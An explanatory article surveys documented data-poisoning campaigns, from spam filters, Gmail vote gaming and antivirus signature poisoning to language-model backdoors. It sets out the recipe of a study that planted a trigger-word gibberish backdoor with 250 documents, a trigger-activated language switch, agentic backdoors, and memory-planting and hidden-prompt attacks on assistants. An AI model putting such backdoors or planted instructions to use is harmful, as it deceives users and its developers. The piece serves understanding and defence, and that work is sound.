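# Documented poisoning campaigns against deployed learning systems

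## What poisoning is, and what would count as a backdoor

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places data where a machine-learning system will learn from it, in order to change how the system behaves. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the operator's computers, only a way to supply data it will learn from. People have been trying this for more than twenty years, first on spam filters and then on recommendation engines, search suggestions, image generators and chatbots.

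Security researchers worry most about one form of poisoning, the backdoor. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Researchers have built many backdoors in laboratories. The evidence from outside the laboratory is much less clear, partly because journalists and quite a few specialists use "poisoning" for attacks that involve no backdoor and sometimes no learning.

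### How a model learns

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are learned from examples rather than set by hand. In a modern neural network, they start out more or less random. A training program runs an example through the model, measures how wrong the output was, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. Then it moves on to the next example. For a spam filter, an example is a labeled email. Older filters just count words, but the counts are parameters too. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and "wrong" means that the model gave too little probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

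The parameters stay fixed after training ends, and the model contains no record of which document changed which parameter. This is a large part of why it is so hard to trace a behaviour to its source.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes three stages of chatbot training. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of internet text that is only partly curated. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of example instructions and responses. In the third stage, people rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

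*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes poisoning in set notation. The victim intends to train on a clean set $\mathcal{D}$ but actually trains on $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p$, where $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the poisoned data. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker controls only $\mathcal{D}_p$.

### Four places where outsiders can reach a system

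Attackers can poison a model through user feedback. If a mail provider retrains its spam filter on labels from a "not spam" button, anyone with enough accounts can influence where the filter draws the line between spam and legitimate mail. Feeding a classifier false labels or feedback to shift its dividing line in the attacker's favour is called model skewing.

Users can poison a chatbot through live conversation only if the operator stores what they type and reuses it or trains on it. A few determined users can then push the chatbot into behavior its makers never wanted, and the best-known case is Microsoft's Tay in March 2016. If the operator neither reuses the conversations nor trains on them, a user can still get the chatbot to say something appalling, but its parameters don't change.

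Attackers can also poison scraped training data. Language models need more text than any company could write or check, so developers take it from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies many training sets. Anyone who can publish a page can try to get it into one. Publishing text mainly so that crawlers or chatbots will pick it up is called seeding. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe this route as passive because the attacker posts the data and waits for a harvesting bot. An attacker who sends samples straight to a spam filter or a chatbot is manipulating the dataset actively.

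Finally, outsiders can influence the pages that a chatbot fetches when it answers a question. Many chatbots now search the web or a store of documents and add what they find to the text from which the model composes its answer. This is called retrieval. Planting pages so that a chatbot fetches and repeats them is retrieval manipulation. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the owner of a planted page takes it down, the effect should end once the search index updates. Retrieval manipulation is easiest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the results. Shaping web content so that chatbots cite or recommend it is also an open commercial trade, called generative engine optimization (GEO).

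Writers often apply the word "poisoning" to retrieval. In July 2026, 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* used "LLM poisoning" (an LLM is a large language model) to mean flooding the web with content meant to shape chatbots' answers. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions* applies the word to a prompt hidden behind a "Summarize with AI" button, or to the assistant's long-term memory.

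That sort of memory is less like learning than the word "memory" suggests. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single email to insert a false note into the files where an assistant keeps notes about its user. The false note can influence answers for a long time, but it is text that the software reloads at each session, and a user who finds it can delete it.

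Specialists also blur the line. In *LLM Grooming*, Danet (2025) separates classical data poisoning from flooding public sources with fabricated narratives, but then describes those narratives as reaching chatbots through training or retrieval, as though it made little difference which. Hershkovitz's chapter on definitions confines poisoning to the training phase, but his executive summary also includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories". He counts the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, as poisoning on both grounds.

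This is reasonable for someone who has just read a false answer and has no particular reason to care whether it came from the model's parameters or a web page. But the distinction matters a great deal for backdoors, because a backdoor, as used here, is something the model has learned. From here on, "poisoning" means an attack on learning, and "retrieval manipulation" means an attack on fetched pages.

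### What the attacker is after

Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning by the attacker's goal. Some attackers only want the system to perform badly, so they feed it enough bad data to raise its error rate overall, hoping the owner will shut it down.

Other attackers want the system to go wrong about one thing and stay reliable elsewhere. In the survey's terms, they target particular inputs, such as one person's photograph. For a chatbot, the equivalent target is one subject. The model might answer sensibly about everything except a certain company, which it praises. Everyone who asks about the company gets the praise, including the developer's own testers.

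With a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that all contain the trigger and show the behaviour the attacker wants, so the model learns to connect the two, but nothing looks wrong until the trigger appears in its input. Goldblum and colleagues note that the attacker or someone else must act twice, first to put the poison into the training data and later to put the trigger into the finished system's input.

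### A backdoor, step by step

The clearest worked example is from October 2025. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a team drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), set out to plant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish on cue. They wrote each poisoned document to a fixed recipe:

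1. Take an ordinary document from the Pile, a public collection of text, and keep only its opening, at a random length of up to 1,000 characters.
2. Add the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets.
3. Add between 400 and 900 tokens picked at random from a whole vocabulary. The result is a soup of word fragments and symbols from many languages.

This should work because training rewards a model for predicting the next token well. In these documents, any token is as likely as any other after the trigger, so the best prediction gives every token the same probability. A model that samples from that distribution produces nonsense. Hardly any other text on the web looks like this, so the model learns to associate the nonsense with the trigger.

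The team then trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. For the largest model, this came to about 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They trained every configuration with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

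The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. For a text of $N$ tokens to which a model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$. A perplexity of 50 means roughly as much uncertainty as choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly degraded.

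The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger was raising perplexity by more than 200. The amount of clean text mattered surprisingly little. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

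The near-constant results still vary somewhat between models. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, 250 poisoned documents end up having a noticeably weaker effect on the smallest model than on the others. The two largest models begin to react after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may be why a total of 100 was not enough.

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour than gibberish on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point on text that switched from English to German after three Latin-looking words. They then measured how often the trigger caused the switch, and how often the model stayed in English without a trigger and after a similar-looking but wrong one. By the end, the trigger caused the switch almost every time, and ordinary English text was unaffected. In some runs the wrong trigger occasionally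 caused the switch too, but further clean training mostly corrected this, which helps the attacker.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor fire more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A curve they fitted to the fine-tuning results has the number of poisoned examples growing only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. (They warn that many other formulas would fit the same points about equally well.)

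So much for what worked. The limits are just as important, and most of them come from the researchers themselves.

The team tested gibberish, a change of language and, in the fine-tuning runs, compliance with harmful requests. They pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might well remove a backdoor without the developer ever knowing it was there. An experiment in the appendix suggests that this could happen. When the team fine-tuned the Pythia models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about a hundred such examples brought it below 30%. The team acknowledges in the paper's ethics statement that "we do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

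The researchers put the documents into the training set themselves. Anthropic's summary treats getting them in as the attacker's real difficulty. Someone who could guarantee that a single web page would end up in a training set would not need 250 of them, because they could make that page longer. The study therefore measures how many documents are enough once they are in the training set, but not how hard it is to get them there.

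A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly closed the post-training gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents (programs that carry out commands on a computer). The backdoor survived strongly in the best case, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, but only barely with 2,500 poisoned documents. These were small models in a laboratory, and the researchers again inserted the poison themselves.

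### Four tests for a backdoor

Since people use the word so freely, it helps to have a fixed set of questions to put to any reported attack.

1. Did the parameters change? In the 250-document study they did, because the researchers trained the models on the poison; in a chatbot that repeats a page it fetched a second ago they did not.
2. Is there a specific trigger? The bracketed SUDO is one, whereas "any question about this politician" is a subject, and a model with slanted answers on a subject is biased rather than backdoored.
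3. Is behaviour normal without the trigger? Pythia went on writing English when the Latin-looking words were absent; a chatbot that has started insulting everybody fails.
4. Can the attacker use it at will? Anyone who knew the SUDO string could put it on a web page and garble the output of a poisoned model that fetched the page, but a propagandist has to wait for strangers to ask the right question.

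The definition has borderline cases. Some researchers would relax the first test, and Hu and colleagues mention earlier work that uses the term "backdoors" for content planted in an agent's memory or retrieval store. The trigger also need not be a single odd-looking string. In their most successful version, it was any file path containing the word "anthropic", including paths that appeared nowhere in the poison. The victim's own request supplies such a trigger, so the attacker chooses the victim in advance but doesn't control when the backdoor is triggered. That still seems close enough to "at will" to pass the test.

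An attack that fails the tests for a backdoor can still be harmful. A filter that continually lets fraud through is worse for its users than a backdoor that is never triggered.

### Four levels of evidence

A separate question is how much anyone has actually shown. Reports of poisoning often establish that somebody tried and then move on to the consequences as if the steps in between were obvious. They can be told apart like this:

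1. Somebody made an attempt. An activist posts a page of nonsense and announces that it is bait for AI crawlers.
2. The data got in. A researcher finds the activist's page in a copy of a training set.
3. Behaviour changed. A filter that let a newsletter through last month blocks it this month.
4. Someone traced the change to that data. Hu and colleagues trained comparison models without the poison, and these never issued the attacker's command, with the trigger or without it.

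Evidence for the levels does not always appear in order. Users can see a chatbot start behaving strangely when nobody knows what went into it, which is evidence at the third level but not the second.

Most real cases get stuck at the fourth. The clean way to reach it is to retrain the same model without the suspect data, which no outsider can do with a commercial system. Retrieval is easier to trace because many chatbots link to the pages they used. Proof of retrieval manipulation should therefore be better than proof of poisoning proper, but that difference is a poor guide to how common each is.

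### The attacks nobody noticed

Cinà and colleagues list several real incidents to support their claim that poisoning already happens in practice. These include Tay, similar incidents involving a Chinese and a Korean chatbot, and the manipulation of search engines' auto-complete. In another, a group of extremists tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would return them. All of these incidents became known because their results were offensive or embarrassing and publicly visible.

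A well-made backdoor would have none of those properties. Hershkovitz points out that a well-designed poisoned model keeps its accuracy on clean data and passes routine evaluation. After pretraining, the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues tested scored within a point of the clean ones on the average of several standard benchmarks. A user who never types the trigger has nothing to report, and an attacker with a working backdoor has good reason to keep it secret.

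So the absence of any known backdoor of this kind in a public chatbot is weak evidence that none exists. How weak depends on the chance that somebody would have found one by now, which nobody knows. If that chance were 10%, for example, the lack of a discovery would multiply the odds that a backdoor exists by 0.9, barely changing them. If it were 90%, the odds would fall to a tenth of what they were.

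The absence of known cases is equally weak evidence for the opposite view, that skilled attackers must exist because nobody has caught them. We would also expect no known cases if no one had succeeded, and attackers face real obstacles, including getting text into the right training set and making the behaviour survive post-training. Hershkovitz calls attacks on the training stages "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs", while the same primer's summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The two statements are compatible only because the second covers much more, including Tay and planted web pages.

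## Spam filters and malware scanners, 2002 to 2018

Spammers can influence a spam filter unusually easily because they write much of the mail it learns from. They also make money when the filter gets it wrong.

### How a word-counting filter works

Word-counting filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published his essay *A Plan for Spam* in 2002. He argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but would always have to deliver their message, so software that recognised the message would beat them.

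Such a filter records the share of spam and the share of legitimate mail that contain each word. If a word appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 legitimate ones, its spam score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.001), or about 0.995, which is strong evidence of spam. A word that is equally common in both scores 0.5 and is no evidence either way.

The filter then has to combine the scores of all the words in a message. In 2008 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out how SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, did this. It first adjusts each word's raw score $P_S(w)$ for how often it has seen the word:

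$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the score SpamBayes assumes for a word it has never seen, and $s$ sets how much weight that assumption gets. A word that has turned up hundreds of times keeps almost exactly its raw score. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, and of the rest it uses at most the 150 that lie furthest from 0.5. From these $n$ words it computes

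$$I = \frac{1+H-S}{2}, \qquad H = 1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big)$$

where $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $S$ is the same as $H$ but with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. If nearly all the words look like spam, $H$ is close to 1, $S$ is close to 0, and the message scores close to 1. By default SpamBayes treats anything up to 0.15 as legitimate and anything above 0.9 as spam. It labels everything in between "unsure".

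When a user marks a message as spam, the filter adds to the spam count of every word in it, and a "not spam" report adds to the legitimate counts. Model skewing exploits these updates. Suppose a spammer sends 200 more messages containing the word from the example, and accomplices report them all as legitimate. The word now appears in 201 of 1,200 legitimate messages, so its legitimate rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1675 and its score falls to about 0.54. SpamBayes would then ignore the word, so it would no longer count for or against a message.

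### Padding a message and poisoning a filter

Most early attacks on these filters were what researchers call evasion rather than poisoning. Spammers padded their messages with innocent words and left the filter itself unchanged. For example, a message in which SpamBayes finds 20 words that each score 0.995 gets a score of almost 1. Adding five words that each score 0.005 lowers the message's score to about 0.68, which SpamBayes labels "unsure" rather than spam. The filter's word counts stay the same, so the next spammer has to add padding too.

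Spammers have difficulty knowing which words a particular person's filter treats as innocent. A year after his first essay, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were trying to add good words and use fewer bad ones, but that neither trick was working yet. His own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

Spammers continued to evade filters after word-counting filters fell out of use. Years later, one noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. He put a list of reputable web domains in the first part, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written from within Google's anti-abuse effort, describes the case.

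A padded message can also poison a filter that later trains on it. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), written by the developer of a rival filter called POPFile, examined this idea. Postini, an email security company, had claimed that padding spam with legitimate-seeming words got it past the filter and then, when users corrected the mistake, trained the filter to associate those words with spam.

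A 2004 Boing Boing post described how a big spammer could deliberately mistrain spam filters by adding a chosen word to all his mail. As users reported the mail, their filters would learn to treat the word as a sign of spam, and would later block innocent messages that contained it. The post added that an attacker could target one person by repeatedly sending them spam with the word in it. The attack was hypothetical when the post appeared, and the Berkeley group built it in 2008.

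### The SpamBayes experiments

Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker with very little power. The attacker could send email to a victim who retrained the spam filter on incoming mail, and could write anything in the body but not control the headers. Every attack message would enter the training set correctly labeled as spam, so the attacker did not need accomplices to mark messages as "not spam".

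In the dictionary attack, each message contains a long list of ordinary words. One version used all 98,568 words in an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which included slang and misspellings that people use in email. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it treats all those words as more likely to indicate spam.

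The team started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. When the attack messages were built from the Usenet list, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The team judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that error rate, and a user who switches it off sees all the spam.

Just 1% of the messages can do so much damage because most words are rare. To illustrate with made-up counts, suppose that before the attack a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. It scores 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 attack messages, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and scores 0.68. If it appeared in 1,000 legitimate messages instead of 50, its score would rise only from 0.005 to 0.09. The attack therefore has little effect on the scores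 of the most common words but greatly raises those of rarer words, and an ordinary email contains many rarer words.

The 1% figure also makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, as the researchers pointed out, because the messages were few but very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An administrator who looked at message sizes would probably have noticed the attack.

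The focused attack is quieter. Here the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and fills the attack messages with words that are likely to be in it: the competitor's name, its products, its employees. The team picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and sent 300 attack messages to a filter trained on 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.)

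One of the two defences tested, Reject On Negative Impact, measures the harm each new message would do before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares how well the two versions classify 50 others. It repeats this with five different samples and discards the new message if it does too much harm. On average, each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly accepted emails by at least 6.8 out of 50, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The defence rejected every dictionary-attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

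To achieve this, the provider must run extra training for every message the filter might learn from. The defence also failed completely against the focused attack, because that attack affects how the filter classifies an email that hasn't arrived yet. Filtering of existing mail doesn't get worse, so the test doesn't detect the attack.

The other defence, the dynamic threshold, moved the filter's cut-off points to match the rise in scores. The team trained a filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, the filter classified no legitimate mail as spam and only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also classified nearly all the spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were just 1% of the inbox, so a user would still have had to sort through it by hand.

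This was a laboratory test. The mail came from a research collection of 92,189 messages, built on email from the energy company Enron, and the researchers inserted the poison themselves. They showed that such messages would mistrain a real, widely downloaded program, and they traced the change to the poison by comparing poisoned filters with clean ones. They did not show that any spammer had used the attack. They also noted that attack messages labeled as legitimate could be even more powerful, because they could get spam into the inbox. Spammers were already supplying such false labels by the time researchers studied a large webmail service.

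### False votes at webmail providers

*The War Against Spam*, by three Google engineers (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), describes an early version of Gmail's defences that recorded how much spam and legitimate mail came from each source, such as a domain or an IP address. These counts came from Gmail's own classifier and from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail used them to calculate a reputation score for each source, and immediately labelled messages from sources with very low scores as spam. A second system used the clicks to learn new filtering rules.

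Under this arrangement, a spammer who can collect enough "Not Spam" clicks protects the address he sends from, whatever his messages contain. The shortage of honest reports of wrongly blocked mail probably helps him, because false votes have more influence when honest ones are scarce. The engineers explained that users click only when they see a mistake, and many hardly ever open their spam folder. They described the shortage as a difficulty in training the filter, not as a security hole.

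In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) reported evidence of large-scale "vote gaming attacks" in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over many users' accounts and were already using them to send mail. They had also begun using bots, or automated programs, to log in to the accounts and vote "not spam" on the spam that arrived there. The researchers' method, which groups accounts with similar behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

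The false votes were in the provider's own data, so they certainly reached a working system. According to the team, the votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. That is a change in the system's behaviour, but the 1.1 million figure counts suspicious accounts and doesn't measure how much extra spam got through.

### The attempts on Gmail

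Bursztein described the same tactic at Gmail seven years later. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein's account of attacks on Google's spam filter is good evidence that people try poisoning, and it is often cited as proof that poisoning happens in practice. However, he doesn't say how many false reports there were, how much they changed the filter, or whether more spam reached inboxes. Outsiders can't check, since only Google has the data. Google had no obvious reason to invent the attacks, though it could only report the ones it noticed.

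He says more about how to stop them. He first recommends limiting how much any small group of users or IP addresses can contribute to the training data. The provider can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further report from the same person less weight. Suppose the 200 false reports in the toy filter above came from ten accounts, and the filter accepted at most two from each. Only 20 would count, so the word would appear in 21 of 1,020 "legitimate" messages and score 0.91 instead of 0.54, which is still strong evidence of spam.

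A cap does nothing, however, if the 200 reports come from 200 accounts, and it would hardly affect a spammer with even a small fraction of the accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found. Bursztein says that limits on what each account or address can do are a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and addresses. The cap makes the attack more expensive, which may deter many spammers but presumably not the "most advanced" groups that worried him.

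Google's engineers can also compare each newly trained classifier with its predecessor. They might run the new version on live mail without acting on its decisions, try it on a small share of users, or test it on past messages. If it accepts a batch of mail that the old version blocked, they can find out why before releasing it to everyone. But legitimate updates also change the filter's decisions, because spam keeps changing. An attacker who shifted the boundary between spam and legitimate mail slightly with each update might never cause a change large enough to notice.

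Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must handle correctly before launch. Because the collection stays the same while the classifier changes, it reveals slow drift, but only for messages like the ones it contains. An attack aimed at a kind of mail nobody thought to include would go undetected, for much the same reason that the focused attack got past the Berkeley group's defence.

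Bursztein distinguishes model skewing from what he calls feedback weaponization, in which attackers use complaints or bad reviews to make a system penalize legitimate content. The same distinction applies to malware scanners, where most known attacks made harmless files look dangerous.

### Antivirus companies that copied each other

An antivirus scanner traditionally compares each file with signatures, patterns that identify known malicious programs. As those programs multiplied rapidly, security companies automated much of the analysis and began sharing suspicious files. Many of the files passed through VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects information on suspicious files and distributes it to the companies. One company's verdict on a file could therefore influence what a dozen other products learned to block.

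The Russian company Kaspersky Lab drew attention to this in January 2010. In an experiment that it presented to journalists in Moscow, someone created ten harmless files and VirusTotal received the information that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. The figures come from a Reuters investigation of 2015, reprinted as iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. (Reuters has Kaspersky creating the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credits a German computer magazine.)

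Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the antivirus products did. Sharov said that Dr.Web itself had never labeled the files malicious. Both companies said they wanted to expose rivals who copied verdicts without checking them, but the results also showed how an attacker could get clean files flagged.

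### Microsoft's scanner in March 2013

Attackers used this weakness against Microsoft three years later. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's scanner began to treat three legitimate programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Two Microsoft researchers, Jia and Batchelder (2013), wrote in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the company fixed the errors within eight hours and then discovered that attackers had poisoned its automated systems the day before.

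Their conference slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain the method:

1. The attacker took clean programs and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, both Microsoft's and other companies', into a part of the file that programs use for things such as icons and text.
2. The attacker sent about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.
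3. Many security companies shared the files again and wrote signatures for them.
4. Microsoft's automation took the files for disguised malware and generated a signature of its own, but the signature matched the clean code in them.

The genuine programs contained the same clean code, so the scanner blocked them too. A partner company also had a false detection because of a copied signature.

In a second wave, which began on 29 April, the attacker submitted about 2,000 junk files, apparently to find files whose short digital fingerprint would match that of some unrelated file. One of these nearly caused another false detection. Two crafted files also appeared in the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used in August to compare antivirus products. A product that failed to flag them could have lost marks, which would have given its maker a reason to start flagging them.

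Microsoft began looking for crafted clean files and used only narrow signatures on them. It required a stronger fingerprint match, watched for unusual patterns in the reports from customers' computers, and stopped its automation from giving weight to other companies' detections. Batchelder and Jia also wanted companies that shared a file to vouch for where it came from.

The evidence is much better here than in the Gmail case because Microsoft had the submitted files, the faulty signatures and the customers' complaints, and traced the complaints back to the files. The account is Microsoft's own, but a security company is unlikely to invent a story that embarrasses it.

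This case belongs here because the system drew a general rule from the attacker's files and applied it to everyone else's, though it arguably wasn't machine learning. The slides describe a system that classified files automatically and then generated signatures from them. The attack changed the list of signatures, not a set of trained weights. Google's reputation scores were "learning" in a similarly loose sense.

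### The allegations against Kaspersky

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Dennis Batchelder, one of the two Microsoft researchers, told his staff not to try, because he cared more about fixing the weakness the whole industry shared.

In August 2015 Reuters reported a claim by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly spent more than a decade tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). They said engineers would inject bad code into a common piece of software and send it anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would come to treat the clean original as malicious too. Both said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his software.

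Kaspersky Lab strongly denied the accusation, calling such conduct "unethical, dishonest" and of questionable legality. It said that it had also been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated its scanner into misclassifying files from the gaming platform Steam and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru.

The two accusers were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence that connected Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. He also questioned the timing of the story, which came out when relations between Russia and the United States were bad.

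The former employees said the campaign peaked between 2009 and 2013. This roughly matches the account of the former chief technology officer of the antivirus company AVG, who recalled about four years of bad samples, in waves that usually came four times a year and ended in early 2013. The match is weak evidence against Kaspersky, since people inside the industry could have known about the waves whoever was behind them. An executive at Avast, one of the alleged targets, had suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". It is well established that somebody poisoned the scanners, but Kaspersky's involvement remains an allegation.

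### A flood of broken ransomware

Lists of real poisoning attacks regularly include another VirusTotal case. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to the security company McAfee and marks it as a case study from ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a similar collection, gives the details and names the McAfee researcher as Christiaan Beek.

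McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples to a file-sharing platform in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The person had run a single original through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code while trying to preserve its function. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several security companies still classified them as the same ransomware.

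The *Case Studies Page* concludes that the variants "poisoned the dataset" behind the companies' models. That may be true of the data, but it doesn't show that any model changed. A scanner that recognises a broken copy of a ransomware program as that program is doing roughly what its makers intended, especially when the copy is up to 98% identical. Showing an effect would require files that the models classified correctly before the submissions and wrongly afterwards, and the case study reports none. It also doesn't identify the submitter or a motive.

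A better-planned attack could still use this route. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since built AndroVenom, a method that hides tiny malicious patterns in harmless files so that scanners on services like VirusTotal label the files as malware. Developers who use those labels to train new detectors are then training on poisoned data. AndroVenom is a research demonstration, like the SpamBayes experiments.

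### How close these cases come to a backdoor

The SpamBayes experiments pass the test of changed parameters because the poison altered the filter's word counts. Microsoft's scanner passes only if a list of signatures counts as parameters, and nobody outside Google knows whether Gmail's filter does. None of the recorded attacks had a specific trigger. The focused attack comes closest, since it makes the filter block a competitor's email that contains certain words, but the attacker has to wait for the competitor to write that email, so can't use the effect at will. The dictionary attack badly fails the test of normal behaviour elsewhere, while the focused attack leaves most other mail unaffected and the Microsoft attack caused only a few false detections.

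A word-counting filter could still contain something very like a backdoor. A spammer could invent five words, put them in 200 messages and have accomplices report all the messages as legitimate. The filter would learn to treat these words, which no one else uses, as strong signs of legitimate mail. The spammer could then add them to any later message, and in the example above, five such words were enough to move the message from "spam" to "unsure". But each time a recipient correctly reported a message containing the words as spam, their spam scores would rise, and in the toy filter 200 such reports would bring them to exactly 0.5. Bursztein describes no such attack at Gmail, where the spammers he saw were trying to move the boundary for their mail in general.

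## Ratings, search rankings and recommendations, 2002 to 2026

Shops, search engines and social networks rank things by what people do, such as viewing pages, creating links and leaving comments. People can try to raise something's ranking by faking this behaviour, much as spammers faked "not spam" reports. Some of these systems learn a pattern from the behaviour and apply it to other people. Others only count it, so the effect disappears once the operator removes the false entries.

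In review bombing, a crowd gives a product or a film the lowest possible score, often for reasons that have little to do with its quality. If 200 buyers have given a product an average of 4.5 stars and 300 people then give it one star each, the average falls to 2.4. Because the rating is a simple average, it immediately returns to 4.5 if the shop deletes the 300 reviews.

### How a shop learns which products go together

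Shops often choose recommendations by collaborative filtering, which uses the interests of other customers rather than the content of the products. Amazon described one form in a patent filing, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000). Its software identified pairs of products that attracted the same customers and recommended one to people interested in the other.

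Pavlidis, in *More on the Method Used by Amazon*, gives the formula. Each product has a list with one entry per user, which is 1 if the user bought the product and 0 if not. The relation between products $A$ and $B$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A \, n_B}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who bought each product, and $n_{AB}$ is the number who bought both. The same formula works for page views. Suppose 100 people have viewed one book, 20 have viewed another, and one has viewed both. The similarity is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 20}$, or about 0.02, so the shop has no reason to show the books together. If someone then uses fifty fake accounts to view both books, the similarity rises to $51/\sqrt{150 \times 70}$, or about 0.50.

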